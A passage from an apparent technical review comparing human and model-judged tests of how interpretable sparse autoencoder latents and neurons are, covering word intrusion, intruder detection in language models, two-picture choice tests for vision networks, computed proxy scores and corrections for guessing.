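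It would also help to let raters answer "I don't know this material". Under the Anthropic rubric, a rater who can't form a hypothesis gives 0, whether the examples are unrelated or are consistent strings in a format the rater doesn't know. Recording these cases separately would let researchers send units with unfamiliar examples to someone who can read them.

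## Finding the example that does not belong

In a blind rating, a generous rater can raise a unit's score. That is harder in an intruder test, because each trial has a right answer that the participant doesn't know. But the score still depends heavily on which examples and intruder the researcher chooses.

### Word lists from topic models

The test comes from work on topic models, which find groups of words that tend to occur together in a collection of documents. Each topic gives every word in the vocabulary a probability. Researchers usually printed the most probable words of a few topics to show that the topics made sense. Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues (2009), in *Reading Tea Leaves*, turned this into an experiment they called word intrusion. They took the five most probable words of a topic, added a sixth from elsewhere, shuffled them, and asked people which word didn't belong. Given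 dog, cat, horse, apple, pig and cow, most people pick apple.

The intruder had to be a word with a low probability in the topic being tested, since otherwise it might belong there. It also had to have a high probability in some other topic, because people might reject a rare word just for being rare.

Eight workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk judged each topic, and its score was the share of them who found the intruder. Random guessing would score about 17%, or one in six. Chang and colleagues tested three kinds of topic model on *New York Times* and Wikipedia articles, and average scores ranged from roughly 65% to 80%. The kind that was usually best at predicting unseen documents produced the topics in which people were worst at finding the intruder, and an SAE's loss can similarly be a poor guide to how well people can interpret its latents.

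One bad example in a good set can cause a low score. One low-scoring topic had the words "committee", "legislation", "proposal", "republican" and "taxis". Seven of the eight workers picked "taxis" as the intruder, but the topic model had put that word in the topic. At most one worker found the real intruder, so the topic scored below chance even though its other four words plainly belong together.

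Chang and colleagues also removed proper nouns from the documents, because participants in their early experiments needed too much encyclopedic knowledge to succeed. Researchers who test latents can't easily do the same, since a latent may respond to names, code or DNA.

In a second task, topic intrusion, people saw a document's title and opening alongside four topics, and had to find the topic that the model had not assigned to the document. *From superposition to sparse codes* (2025) suggests that word intrusion tests specificity (whether the things that activate a unit fit its meaning), while topic intrusion may test sensitivity (whether the unit responds when its meaning is present). The intruder test for latents is based on word intrusion, so it does not test sensitivity either. A latent that responds to kilograms and minutes but not to miles could get a perfect score, because no trial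 would show participants the mentions of miles that it missed.

### Dense and sparse word vectors

The closest thing to a human intruder test of latents against neurons used word embeddings, which give each word a fixed list of numbers. *SPINE* (Subramanian, Pruthi and colleagues, 2017) started from widely used GloVe and word2vec embeddings with 300 numbers per word, few of them zero. Each position in the list is called a dimension and plays much the same role as a neuron. The paper's autoencoder, also called SPINE, turns the 300 numbers into 1,000, each between 0 and 1 and most of them zero, so its dimensions resemble latents.

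For each trial, Subramanian and colleagues took the four words with the highest values on a dimension and added an intruder, a word that ranked in the bottom half of that dimension and in the top 10% of at least one other. Random guessing would find the intruder 20% of the time. The researchers tested 300 dimensions from each set of vectors, with three Mechanical Turk workers per question. The majority's choice counted as the answer, and if all three workers disagreed, they picked one of the workers' choices at random. They also tested SPOWV, an older method of making embeddings sparse.

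| Vectors | Starting from GloVe | Starting from word2vec |
|---|---|---|
| Original dense vectors | 23% | 26% |
| SPOWV | 28% | 42% |
| SPINE | 68% | 75% |

People could barely find the intruder among words from the dense dimensions, even though they saw only each dimension's strongest words, which usually make a unit seem most interpretable. This is good evidence that an autoencoder can turn uninterpretable coordinates into interpretable ones. It is weaker evidence about language models, because a word embedding gives a word the same numbers in every sentence, and the embedding's coordinates haven't passed through a function such as ReLU.

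The comparison with SPOWV was also uneven. Subramanian and colleagues chose SPINE's settings using an automatic measure of how well a dimension's top words go together, which earlier research had found to track human judgments. They ran SPOWV with its authors' recommended settings. SPINE was therefore tuned for something close to the test, which may explain part of its lead.

The workers often agreed on a wrong answer. For the dense GloVe dimensions, at least two of the three chose the same word in 76% of questions, but the final answer was right in only 23%. So in more than half of all questions, two or three workers agreed on a word that did belong to the dimension. Random guessing would have produced agreement on a wrong word in about 42% of questions, so some of the wrong answers must reflect a shared impression that a particular word was odd, as with "taxis".

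Participants may also fail because they don't notice what the other words have in common. In *Word Equations* (2020), some participants received a label for the dimension as a hint, and accuracy was higher with the hint than without it (p = 0.040). So a low score without a hint can mean that the pattern is hard to spot rather than absent.

### Moving from words to passages

Paulo and Belrose adapted the test to SAE latents, using passages of text because many latents are active on several tokens in a row. They trained SAEs on the MLP outputs of four layers of SmolLM2, a small open language model with 135 million parameters. Each SAE had about 32,000 latents, 32 of which were active at a time.

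In each trial, a judge sees a numbered list of five examples. Four activate the latent and come from one randomly chosen decile of its ten activation deciles, and the other doesn't activate it. A latent's score is the share of trials in which the judge correctly picks the non-activating example, averaged over the deciles.

Every passage is 32 tokens long, so raters can't identify the intruder by its length. The limit also keeps the task short, but it may cut off the context that a latent responds to. For example, if a latent tracks who is speaking in a long dialogue, the passage may not include the speaker's name.

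The intruder comes from examples that activate other latents, so it is an ordinary example of something else. The second condition in word intrusion serves the same purpose. If the researchers used arbitrary text, the intruder might be a fragment of broken formatting, which would stand out next to almost anything.

In the four activating examples, the display highlights the tokens on which the latent is active. Without highlights, a judge might see that all four passages concern cooking but miss that the latent responds to the quantities. The intruder has no such tokens, so Paulo and Belrose disguised it by highlighting random tokens, as many as the other four passages had on average, rounded down.

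Highlighting random tokens in the intruder can give it away. The highlights might fall on "kg" and "minutes" in the genuine passages, but on a comma and half of a surname in the intruder. A judge who has no idea what the latent stands for could then pick the intruder because its highlighting seems arbitrary. Every intruder in the pool activates some other latent, so a simple fix would be to highlight the tokens that activate that other latent. The highlights in all five passages would then follow a pattern.

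Taking all four examples from one decile keeps their activation strengths similar, so a weak example is less likely to look like the intruder among three strong ones. It also gives a separate accuracy for each part of the activation range. But a trial never mixes the latent's strongest examples with its weakest, so a change of meaning between them can go unnoticed.

### Easy and hard intruders

Suppose a latent is active on quantities in recipes, and a trial shows four of these quantities and one intruder. If the intruder is a sentence about a piano, the judge can find it by noticing that the other four are about food, contain numbers, or sound like instructions. If it is "the beam is 250 cm long", it also contains a number, so only the other two clues help. If it is "bake until golden", the judge has to notice that it has no number. The same latent will probably score lower as the intruder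 gets closer to its meaning.

Randomly chosen intruders are usually easy to spot, so a high score with them is evidence only that the latent's examples share something most text lacks. The three base64 latents in the Anthropic study would all pass such a test, since base64 looks nothing like English. To find out whether each has its own meaning, a researcher would have to use base64 strings that activate one of the other two as intruders.

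*SAEExplainer* (2026) tested written explanations in a related way. Annotators read an explanation of a latent and chose between a text that activates it and one with a similar meaning that doesn't. This harder choice is a better check of where the latent's meaning ends, though the result also depends on the explanation.

Intruders can be unintentionally hard to spot. In the 2009 study, the topic model that scored worst with people was designed to find correlated topics. Chang and colleagues suggest that this may have hurt its score, since an intruder from a closely related topic is hard to spot. A large SAE could have the same problem, because its dictionary may contain dozens of latents for nearly the same thing. If intruders are drawn from examples that activate other latents, some may closely resemble the examples they are mixed with. A study that compares dictionaries of different sizes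 should use the same pool of intruders for all of them.

### What the judges found

Paulo and Belrose did the task themselves, judging 105 latents, about 26 per layer, with 10 to 20 trials for most of them. They found the intruder 64% of the time on average, compared with the 20% expected from guessing. A judge who knew the answer in 55% of trials and guessed in the rest would get the same score. About a third of the latents scored above 80%, and one in seven scored below 30%, not far from chance.

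Average accuracy was 78% in the highest deciles. It fell by up to about 20 percentage points towards the lowest decile but stayed clearly above chance. This agrees with the blind ratings in the Anthropic study, where weaker activations also fitted the interpretation less well. Accuracy for the most interpretable latents stayed above 75% even in their lowest deciles, which Paulo and Belrose take as evidence that weak activations carry information. They are probably right, but the result partly follows from how they selected these latents. Each had to average at least 80% across the deciles, so its accuracy couldn't be low in many of them.

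In the 2025 preprint, Paulo and Belrose reported an average of 65% across 56 latents, so nearly doubling the sample hardly changed the result. The fractions of latents above 80% and below 30% are also the same in the preprint, so those two figures may not have been updated for the larger sample.

The judges had helped to design the test, and they saw each latent many times. They shuffled the latents so that few consecutive trials came from the same one, but a person who has seen four examples about tides may recognize a fifth an hour later. A language model keeps no memory of earlier trials. People generally scored higher than the language models, which Paulo and Belrose consider good news because it suggests that the models don't rely on convoluted patterns that people can't see. Some of the gap may come from people's memory of earlier trials, though. Showing each participant a latent only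 once would remove this advantage but would require many more participants.

On a smaller set of 40 latents, two people's scores had a correlation of 0.87. That is high for scores based on only three to five trials per latent, which are very noisy. Someone who finds the intruder 64% of the time on average would get all four right in 17% of sets of four trials, and at most two right in 45%. If the two people had judged different trials, this noise should have lowered the correlation considerably. They may have judged the same trials, and then an unusually easy or hard intruder would have moved both scores in the same direction.

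The researchers also compared people with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model from Anthropic, and found a rank correlation of 0.83. This supports cautiously using such a model to screen large numbers of latents. In the 40-latent comparison, Claude's correlation was 0.86 with one person and 0.69 with the other. In another analysis in the paper, covering 105 latents, the correlation between human and language-model scores was 0.75. The smallest language model they tried, with 8 billion parameters, found the intruder only 27% of the time and agreed less well with people.

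### Intruders from another decile

In a variant of the test, all five passages activate the latent, but one comes from a different decile. The judge was Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters, the sample was 3,700 latents, and no people took this version.

If a latent stands for one thing and its strength has no meaning, strong and weak examples should look alike and accuracy should be about 20%. If the strength measures a degree, such as how angry a text is, nearby deciles should be hard to tell apart and distant ones easier, and accuracy shouldn't depend on whether the intruder is the strong example or the weak one.

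Llama found a weak intruder among four very strong examples 51% of the time. When the four examples were weak and the intruder was strong, accuracy was as low as about 13%, worse than guessing. Paulo and Belrose conclude that most latents can't be both binary and monosemantic. Because accuracy differed so much between the two cases, they also see no clear evidence of latents that purely measure the degree of something.

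A hypothetical latent shows how the lopsidedness could arise. Suppose all its strong examples share one meaning, while a weak example shares that meaning 61% of the time and otherwise resembles nothing else in the trial. The judge picks the example that has nothing in common with the others, and guesses if there isn't exactly one.

With four strong examples and one weak intruder, the intruder stands out 39% of the time, and the judge guesses among the five the other 61% of the time. Accuracy is then 0.39 + 0.61 × 0.2, or 51%. The 61% was chosen to match the result for Llama. With four weak examples and one strong intruder, the intruder usually shares its meaning with at least one weak example, so the judge picks an unrelated weak example instead. The judge can find the real intruder only by luck, when all five are alike or all five are different, and accuracy falls to about 3%.

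The actual figure, 13%, is less extreme, as one would expect if latents differ and the judge makes mistakes. The results therefore fit the idea that many latents have one meaning that gets diluted at low strengths, though they don't rule out a second meaning at those strengths. The highlights may also have helped Llama, since strong and weak passages could differ in their number of highlighted tokens.

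### The missing comparison with neurons

Paulo and Belrose tested SAE latents and, with language models as judges, transcoder latents. They didn't test any neurons, so their 64% isn't evidence that latents are easier to understand than neurons. As of October 2026, no human intruder test seems to have compared the two in a language model.

Several studies come close to this test. In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), Anthropic researchers inspected 50 random latents and 50 random neurons by hand and found the neurons much less interpretable. The neurons also received lower automated scores in larger samples. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023) found that directions from an SAE scored higher than an image network's neurons on an automatic index, but directions from a simple clustering method scored higher still. In *Sparse Autoencoders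 Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025), people answered 1,000 questions about images that strongly activate different units, to check whether an automatic score of monosemanticity agrees with human judgments of similarity.

Shabalin and Piotrowski made the most relevant recent comparison, using an automated test of how well a judge can tell apart the examples of different units. They treated the positive and negative ends of each neuron as separate units and counted only the strongest activations at each token. Neurons did about as well as transcoder latents when the examples came from the top of the activation range, but their scores fell noticeably more than the latents' when the examples came from the whole range. A human intruder test that used only top-activating examples might therefore miss even a large difference between latents and neurons.

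Intruder detection is also hard to run on neurons, because an intruder has to be a passage that doesn't activate the unit, and for many neurons such passages hardly exist. The average neuron in the Anthropic model had zero activation on 54% of tokens. If tokens were independent, about three in a billion 32-token passages would have no activity. Neighboring tokens aren't independent, so the real rate must be higher, but such passages would still be rare and probably strange. Under the same independence assumption, about 97% of passages would qualify for a latent that is active on one token in a thousand.

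Researchers could find more intruders by highlighting one token in each passage and counting the passage as an intruder if the unit's activation on that token is zero. The same rule would work for latents and neurons. Raising the threshold for "active" would also produce more intruders, but it would hide the neuron's weaker activations, as it does in blind rating.

### How a unit with two meanings scores

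Even if a researcher solves these problems, a neuron that scores 75% may not mostly stand for one thing, because one with two unrelated, equally common meanings can get the same score.

The following calculation is hypothetical and assumes an ideal judge, who recognizes every example's meaning and picks the example that shares its meaning with no other. If there are several such examples, the judge guesses among them. The calculation also assumes that the intruder fits none of the unit's meanings.

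If a neuron responds to Korean text and HTTP requests equally often, each of the four activating examples is as likely to be Korean as HTTP, which gives 16 equally likely combinations.

| The four activating examples | Probability | Which examples stand alone | Chance of finding the intruder |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four have the same meaning | 2/16 | The intruder | 100% |
| Three have one meaning and one has the other | 8/16 | The intruder and the odd activating example | 50% |
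| Two have each meaning | 6/16 | The intruder | 100% |

The judge's accuracy is 2/16 + (8/16 × ½) + 6/16 = 12/16, or 75%. The second meaning lowers the score only when exactly one of the four examples differs from the other three. When two are Korean passages and two are HTTP requests, the intruder is easy to find because it is the only item that matches no other.

The same reasoning works when one meaning is more common. Let p be the share of activating examples with the rarer meaning, and let s = 2p(1 − p), the probability that two randomly drawn examples have different meanings. The judge's accuracy is then

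1 − s + s²

If the second meaning makes up 10% of the examples, s is 0.18 and the accuracy is about 85%. Since s is at most ½, a unit with two meanings always scores at least 75% with this judge, whatever share of the examples each meaning has.

If a unit has four equally common meanings, the most frequent outcome is that two of the examples share a meaning, while the other two and the intruder each have a different one. The judge then has a one-in-three chance of picking the intruder. Over all combinations, the ideal judge's accuracy is about 46%, more than twice the chance level. In their study of protein latents, Jedryszek and Crook counted a latent as interpretable if their language-model judge scored at least 50%, and called this threshold deliberately conservative. It is strict as a test of whether a score is better than luck, but with the ideal judge, a unit with three equally common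 meanings would pass, at 56%.

Sampling by decile can raise the score further. The invented chess and recipe neuron from earlier has only recipes in its lower nine deciles, so the ideal judge always finds the intruder there. In the top decile, with 200 chess examples and 320 recipes, accuracy is about 75%. The average across all ten deciles is about 97.5%, even though the neuron has two unrelated meanings.

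Real judges make mistakes, so the same score can have different causes. A neuron with two clear meanings could score 75%, and so could a latent with one meaning that the judge notices in 69% of trials. The average latent in SmolLM2 scored below 75%. A good score shows that a unit's examples are far from random, but it doesn't prove that the unit has a single meaning.

This matters for comparing latents with neurons because real neurons may be polysemantic in this way. Shabalin and Piotrowski describe neurons whose activating examples form several coherent clusters. If neurons have a few clear meanings while some latents have a single subtle one, an intruder test could make the two look more alike than they are.

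### Getting more out of each trial

One possible remedy is to show more activating examples. In *Decoding Dense Embeddings*, Park, Kim and Ko (2025) showed a language model nine passages that strongly activate a latent and one random passage that doesn't. The latents came from SAEs trained on a document-search model. The language model found the intruder 86% of the time when the SAE used 32 latents per passage, and 76% when it used 128. Guessing would give 10%, compared with 20% in a five-passage trial, so the same scores are further above chance here.

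Unfortunately, adding examples doesn't reliably lower the scores of units with several meanings. The ideal judge would get these results:

| Unit | Four activating examples | Nine activating examples |
|---|---|---|
| One meaning | 100% | 100% |
| Two meanings, split 90% and 10% | 85% | 81% |
| Two equally common meanings | 75% | 98% |
| Four equally common meanings | 46% | 62% |
| No two examples alike | 20% | 10% |

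With nine examples, a common second meaning nearly always appears at least twice, so none of its examples looks like the intruder. The longer trial is therefore worse at detecting a common second meaning, though slightly better at detecting a rare one. If the researcher records only accuracy, a shorter trial may be better. With three activating examples, a unit with two equally common meanings would score 62.5%, where chance is 25%.

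Longer trials are more useful if the participant also sorts the remaining examples into groups. With nine examples to sort, each of two equally common meanings appears at least twice in 96% of trials, compared with 38% when there are four. A participant who finds the intruder and then makes one pile of Korean text and another of HTTP requests has shown that the neuron has two meanings. Each trial takes more time, but the researcher needs fewer trials to find the second meaning.

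An easier option is to record which example the participant picked when the answer was wrong. For a unit that has one meaning in 90% of its examples and another in 10%, the ideal judge makes about three mistakes in 20 trials. In about 99% of such mistakes, the judge picks an example with the rarer meaning. A researcher who reads those examples together would see that they share a topic, such as chess. If the unit has no meaning, the wrong picks should have nothing in common.

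It also helps to give the same trial to several people. When three activating examples share a meaning and the fourth doesn't, the answers should split between the intruder and the fourth example, with almost none for the other three. The eight workers' answers for the "taxis" topic split this way and revealed its odd word, which an accuracy score alone would have hidden. Participants can also report their doubts directly. *From communities to interpretable network and word embedding* (2024) gave annotators a choice of three marks for each word, so they could show when they were hesitating between two candidates.

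Researchers can also reuse wrong picks as intruders in a second round. They place an activating example that participants often mistook for the intruder among four activating examples that nobody picked. If the unit has one meaning and the earlier mistakes were lapses, new participants should pick the reused example little more than 20% of the time. If they keep choosing it, it differs visibly from the others, and the researchers can check whether it belongs to a second meaning.

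## Testing image units by a choice between two pictures

The largest human studies of image networks have instead asked people to choose between two new pictures. This test avoids one difficulty of running intruder tests on neurons, because it only requires pictures that activate the unit less than others do, rather than pictures that produce zero activation.

### How a trial works

The participant sees two sets of nine reference pictures, one on each side of the screen. One set strongly activates the unit, and the other contains the pictures that activate it least. Two new pictures, the queries, appear in the middle, and the participant has to pick the one that strongly activates the unit. In these networks, a neuron usually means a channel, which responds to the same pattern at any position in the picture. Its activation on a picture is the average over all positions.

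Suppose a unit responds to spirals. The strong references might include a snail shell, a coiled rope and a winding staircase, while the weak ones might include lawns and empty skies. If the queries are a curled fern and a brick wall, the fern is the right answer. The participant doesn't have to say what the strong references have in common.

Guessing gives 50% accuracy, so scores look higher than in an intruder test with five options. Someone who knows the answer in 60% of trials and guesses in the rest would score 80% with two pictures and 68% in the five-option test. The queries also usually come from opposite extremes of the activation range, which makes the choice easier.

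The test is also more forgiving of units with several meanings. In an intruder test, an activating example with a rare meaning can look like the intruder. Here the strong query only has to resemble one of the nine strong references. Take a unit with k unrelated and equally common meanings, and the ideal judge from the intruder calculation. The judge picks the query that shares a meaning with any strong reference, and guesses if neither does. The chance that all nine references miss the query's meaning is (1 − 1/k)⁹, so the judge's accuracy is

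1 − ½(1 − 1/k)⁹

| Equally common meanings | Intruder test, four activating examples | Choice between two pictures, nine strong references |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 75% | 99.9% |
| 4 | 46% | 96% |
| 10 | 29% | 81% |

Real neurons also score around 80%. This score can't show that a typical neuron has only one meaning, but it doesn't mean that the neuron has ten, because people are not ideal judges.

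### Early studies of neurons

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues introduced the test in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020) to evaluate synthetic pictures generated to activate a unit as strongly as possible. Ten people familiar with image networks judged 45 units of Inception v1. They chose correctly 92% of the time with photographs as references, 82% with synthetic pictures, and close to 50% with no references.

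In a second experiment, with 23 participants and 80 units, accuracy was 91% for photographs and 72% for synthetic pictures. Accuracy for photographs fell to 73% when participants saw only one strongly activating photograph and no weakly activating ones. Experts did no better than lay people.

Participants also did about as well on randomly chosen units as on units hand-picked for being easy to interpret. Borowski and colleagues concluded that hand-picking makes little difference, but the test may have been too easy to reveal a difference, since accuracy with photographs was above 90%. The researchers were often surprised that participants had found the right picture.

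*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) ran the test on 767 units from nine image networks, about 85 from each. More than 1,900 crowd workers took part, and 30 people judged each unit. Accuracy with photographs was about 80% for every network. Neurons were no clearer in larger networks or in networks trained on more data, and none of the newer networks did better than Inception v1.

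The study also found no meaningful relation between how sparsely a neuron activates and how well people did on its test. This is some evidence against the worry that any rarely active unit will seem to stand for one thing, but few neurons are as sparse as a typical SAE latent.

Zimmermann and colleagues then made the queries harder for two of the networks. They kept the references at the extremes but took queries from the 99th, 95th or 85th percentile of the unit's activations. Even at the 99th percentile, where only 1% of pictures activate the unit more strongly, accuracy dropped sharply, and with synthetic references it fell almost to 50%. Neurons that were easy with extreme queries were not reliably easy with harder ones.

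Even in these harder queries, a picture at the 85th percentile activates the unit more than most pictures do. The drop therefore suggests that people who can recognize the pictures that activate a unit most strongly understand little about how it responds to the rest.

The harder test would be unfair if the references and queries came from two separate groups of activations with different meanings. Zimmermann and colleagues found that the distribution of activations had a single peak and tapered off smoothly, and they argued that both sets of pictures should therefore reflect similar behavior. But a smooth distribution can't rule out a second meaning, because activations for two kinds of picture can overlap. For the ResNet-50 neuron that responds strongly to skiing and more weakly to dogs, the references could easily show skiing and the query a dog. A participant who chose wrongly would still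 have understood the references, and the low score would correctly indicate that the neuron doesn't stand for one thing.

### Finding the answer by elimination

A participant can sometimes choose correctly by ruling out the weak query. If the weak references all show corn and one query shows corn, the other query must be the answer, whatever the unit responds to.

In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) measured how much this helps. They repeated the test with units from two of the networks in the 2023 study, but replaced the strong references with pictures from the middle of each unit's activation ranking, which carry little information about the unit. Participants should then have scored 50%, but they scored 60.0% for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for ViT-B/32, a vision transformer.

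In the 2023 study, ResNet-50 had scored 83% and ViT-B/32 80%. Measured from the new baselines, ResNet-50 gained 23 percentage points and ViT-B/32 about 26, so Colin and colleagues concluded that the ranking reverses. However, ResNet-50 had less room to improve because its baseline was higher. The two networks made about the same share of their possible gains: 23 of 40 points (57.5%) for ResNet-50 and 26.4 of 46.4 (56.9%) for ViT-B/32. A difference of a few points between networks means little without their baselines.

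The same problem could affect a comparison of latents with neurons. If the pictures that activate latents least are more alike than those that activate neurons least, participants could eliminate the wrong answer more often for latents, and the latents would score higher. Researchers could run the test with uninformative references for both kinds of unit, or choose weak references that don't give the answer away.

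### Neurons against directions from a dictionary

Several of the same researchers had already tried to control for elimination when they compared neurons directly with dictionary directions. In *Choosing the right basis for interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2024), they recruited 481 people for three experiments and analyzed the answers of the 392 who passed their checks. Each participant judged either neurons or directions.

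The researchers found the directions with non-negative matrix factorization (NMF) rather than an SAE. NMF approximates each activation vector as a sum of dictionary directions and allows no negative numbers in the directions or their strengths. They preferred it because an SAE's directions can contain negative entries, which never occur in activations after ReLU, and because SAE training is more sensitive to its settings.

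They started with 80 neurons each from the networks ResNet-50 and VGG16. For each neuron, they took the 300 pictures that activate it most strongly and learned a dictionary of ten directions from the whole layer's activations on those pictures. They chose the direction that was most often the strongest of the ten. If a neuron responds to both cats and cars, this should pick out a direction for whichever is more common among its top pictures.

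In the first experiment, participants saw the usual weak references. In the other two, the researchers looked for weak references from the same or related categories as the strong ones. If the strong references showed dogs, for example, the weak ones would also show dogs where possible, so participants couldn't just rule out another kind of object.

| Network and weak references | Accuracy for neurons | Accuracy for NMF directions |
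|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, usual references | 78.8% | 83.5% |
| ResNet-50, matched categories | 76.2% | 85.1% |
| VGG16, matched categories | 77.1% | 81.5% |

All three differences were statistically significant. The gap for ResNet-50 grew when the categories matched, so elimination doesn't seem to explain it. However, when the researchers looked through the trials, they found that their control had only partly worked. Scores for directions rose with depth in both networks, while scores for neurons showed no clear trend.

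This is good evidence from human participants that neurons are not the clearest units in these networks. If participants guessed whenever they didn't know, they knew the answer in about 52% of trials for ResNet-50 neurons and 70% for directions in the matched experiment. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* argues that principal components, the directions along which activations vary most, are also easier to understand than neurons in AlexNet, an early image classifier. So sparse dictionaries may not be the only way to find clearer units than neurons.

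The gap is still much smaller than in the Anthropic rating study. Image neurons may be clearer than neurons in a small language model. The choice test could also hide part of the difference, because a neuron with two or three clear meanings can score nearly as well as a unit with one, and because participants saw only strongly activating reference images.

The result also can't be applied directly to SAE latents. Colin and colleagues fitted each small dictionary to the pictures that most strongly activated one neuron, then kept the dictionary's most prominent direction. A random latent from a dictionary for the whole layer isn't selected this way, and Colin and colleagues leave testing whole-layer dictionaries to future work.

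### Computed scores that stand in for people

Using people to test every unit in a network is too expensive. Zimmermann and colleagues estimated that testing all roughly 7,000 units in Inception v1 would take more than 200,000 answers and cost about $25,000. Several groups have therefore tried to predict human judgments with a computed score.

*Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* scored each unit by the average similarity of the five pictures that activate it most, as measured by an image network. To check the similarity measure, the researchers used it to choose between the pictures in the choice test and compared the results with the choices of the human participants in the 2023 study. Agreement was at most 0.71 in the early layers of ResNet-50, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. It was lower in later layers, so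 they used the score only on an early one.

K-means, which sorts activation vectors into groups and uses the center of each group as a direction, did best on this score. It averaged −0.0159, compared with −0.0188 for the best SAE, in arbitrary units where higher is better. K-means may have had a built-in advantage, because it groups pictures that the network represents similarly, and a direction scores higher when its top pictures are similar. The human data covered only neurons, so nobody checked whether people also found the k-means directions clearer.

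*Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* reports that SAEs raise a computed monosemanticity score, mainly because their latents are sparse and numerous. Its user study found that the score agrees with human perception, which makes the score more credible. But the evidence that SAEs improve on neurons comes from the score, and the human judgments support it only indirectly.

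Two measures can apparently both pass a check against human judgments and still disagree about which SAEs are interpretable. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues, 2026) compared several computed measures on vision SAEs, including the monosemanticity score, and added a new one that adapts the explain-and-predict scoring used on language models to images. A user survey had validated the new measure too, but the established measures correlated neither with it nor with one another.

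### Pointing and describing instead of choosing

*Capability ≠ Interpretability* replaced the choice between two pictures with two other tasks, so that participants could not answer by ruling out a wrong option. In the localizability task, the participant clicks the part of a new picture where a latent should be active. In the semanticity task, the participant writes a short description of what the latent responds to and rates their confidence from 1 to 5.

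Both tasks start with the same synthetic picture and nine photographs, all of which strongly activate the latent, and with heatmaps showing where in each photograph it is active. Colin and colleagues analyzed about 13,400 answers from 377 people.

The latents came from six vision transformers, which process a picture as a grid of small patches. Two were supervised models, trained to classify labeled pictures. The other four were foundation models, meant as a general basis for many tasks. DINOv2 and DINOv3 learn from pictures alone, while CLIP and SigLIP learn from pictures with text. The researchers trained an SAE on each model's final representation, with ten latents for every neuron and 38 latents active at a time.

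For each of 559 pictures, the researchers chose the three latents that mattered most to a classifier built on the model, after excluding latents active on more than 10% of patches. Because this was not a random sample, the results apply to latents that help classify pictures.

A click's score depends on where its value ranks in the heatmap of the new picture. Let p be the share of pixels with a value no higher than the clicked one, and m the same share for the heatmap's average value. The score is

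0.5 × p/m if p is below m, and 0.5 + 0.5 × (p − m)/(1 − m) otherwise

If m is 0.7 and the click ranks above 94% of pixels, the score is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.24/0.3 = 0.9. The researchers treat 0.5 as chance. A participant who always clicked on the main object might score above 0.5 without understanding the latent, so a run with uninformative references would be useful here too.

People wrote the descriptions, and the scores were computed with models. "Plausibility" is the similarity, measured with a CLIP model, between a description and the parts of the photographs where the latent is most active. Its chance level is 0.19. "Agreement" is the similarity, measured with a language model, between different people's descriptions of the same latent.

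| Model | Localizability (out of 100) | Plausibility | Agreement | Confidence (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S, supervised, smaller | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B, supervised | 86.0 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

Latents from all four foundation models scored lower than those from ViT-B, the supervised model of the same size. This result seems solid for SigLIP and DINOv2 but less certain for CLIP and DINOv3, where the size of the gap depends on how the heatmaps are made. When Colin and colleagues rescored the same clicks with another kind of heatmap, ViT-B scored 73.8, DINOv3 72.4 and CLIP 72.2, which reduced ViT-B's lead over the other two from about six points to less than two.

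Participants were most confident about DINOv2, although its latents scored lowest on localizability and agreement. This is a reason to be wary of rubrics, such as Anthropic's, that award points for a rater's confidence.

Better performance on standard vision tasks did not go with clearer latents. Two other properties did. One is locality, meaning how far a latent's activation concentrates in a small part of the picture. Colin and colleagues measured it with

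H = (√n − Σx_i / √(Σx_i²)) / (√n − 1)

where n is the number of pixels in the heatmap and x_i is the value at pixel i. In a heatmap of 10,000 pixels, a latent equally active on 100 of them and inactive elsewhere has H = 0.91, while one active on a quarter of them has 0.51. Across the six models, average locality had a rank correlation of 0.91 with localizability and 0.99 with plausibility. A small active region probably makes it easier to see what the nine photographs share.

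The other property is agreement with people about broad similarities, such as whether a buffalo is more like a spider or like grass. Its correlation with localizability was 0.84 on one dataset of human judgments and 0.71 on another, though the second correlation was not statistically significant. Agreement about fine distinctions, such as those between two species of butterfly, did not predict clearer latents.

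Six models are too few to show whether either property makes latents clearer or just tends to accompany something that does. DINOv3 is suggestive because its training encourages local features and its latents scored almost nine points higher than DINOv2's for localizability, but the two models also differ in other ways.

Using an SAE evidently isn't enough to make a network's units clear to people. The SAEs for ViT-B and DINOv2 had the same number of latents and the same number active at a time, yet their localizability scores were 15 points apart. Better reconstruction doesn't explain the gap either, since SigLIP's SAE reconstructed its activations the most accurately of the six, but its latents were among the hardest to understand.

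The main study did not test neurons from the same models, so these latents could still be much clearer than those neurons. An appendix reports that 80 units of DINOv2 averaged 0.56 in a pilot. It calls them neurons, but the main text calls them features. If they were neurons scored for localizability, the latents' 0.71 would be a considerable improvement, but the description is too ambiguous to rely on.

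## Turning judgements into a comparison

Each test produces many separate judgements, such as right or wrong picks, scores out of 14, or answers of "yes" or "maybe". To compare latents with neurons, researchers have to turn these judgements into a difference between the two groups and estimate how much of that difference could be due to chance.

### Correcting for guesses

Guessing inflates scores more when there are fewer options. The usual correction is

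(accuracy − chance) / (1 − chance)

which gives 0 for pure guessing and 1 for a perfect score. An accuracy of 64% with five options, close to what people scored on SmolLM2 latents, becomes (0.64 − 0.20)/0.80 = 0.55. An accuracy of 80% in a choice between two pictures becomes 0.60. The gap between 64% and 80% almost disappears, though one test may still be harder than the other.

The corrected score equals the share of trials in which people knew the answer, but only if they guessed among all the options in the other trials. A participant who can always rule out two of the five examples and guesses among the other three gets a corrected score of 0.17 without ever knowing the answer.

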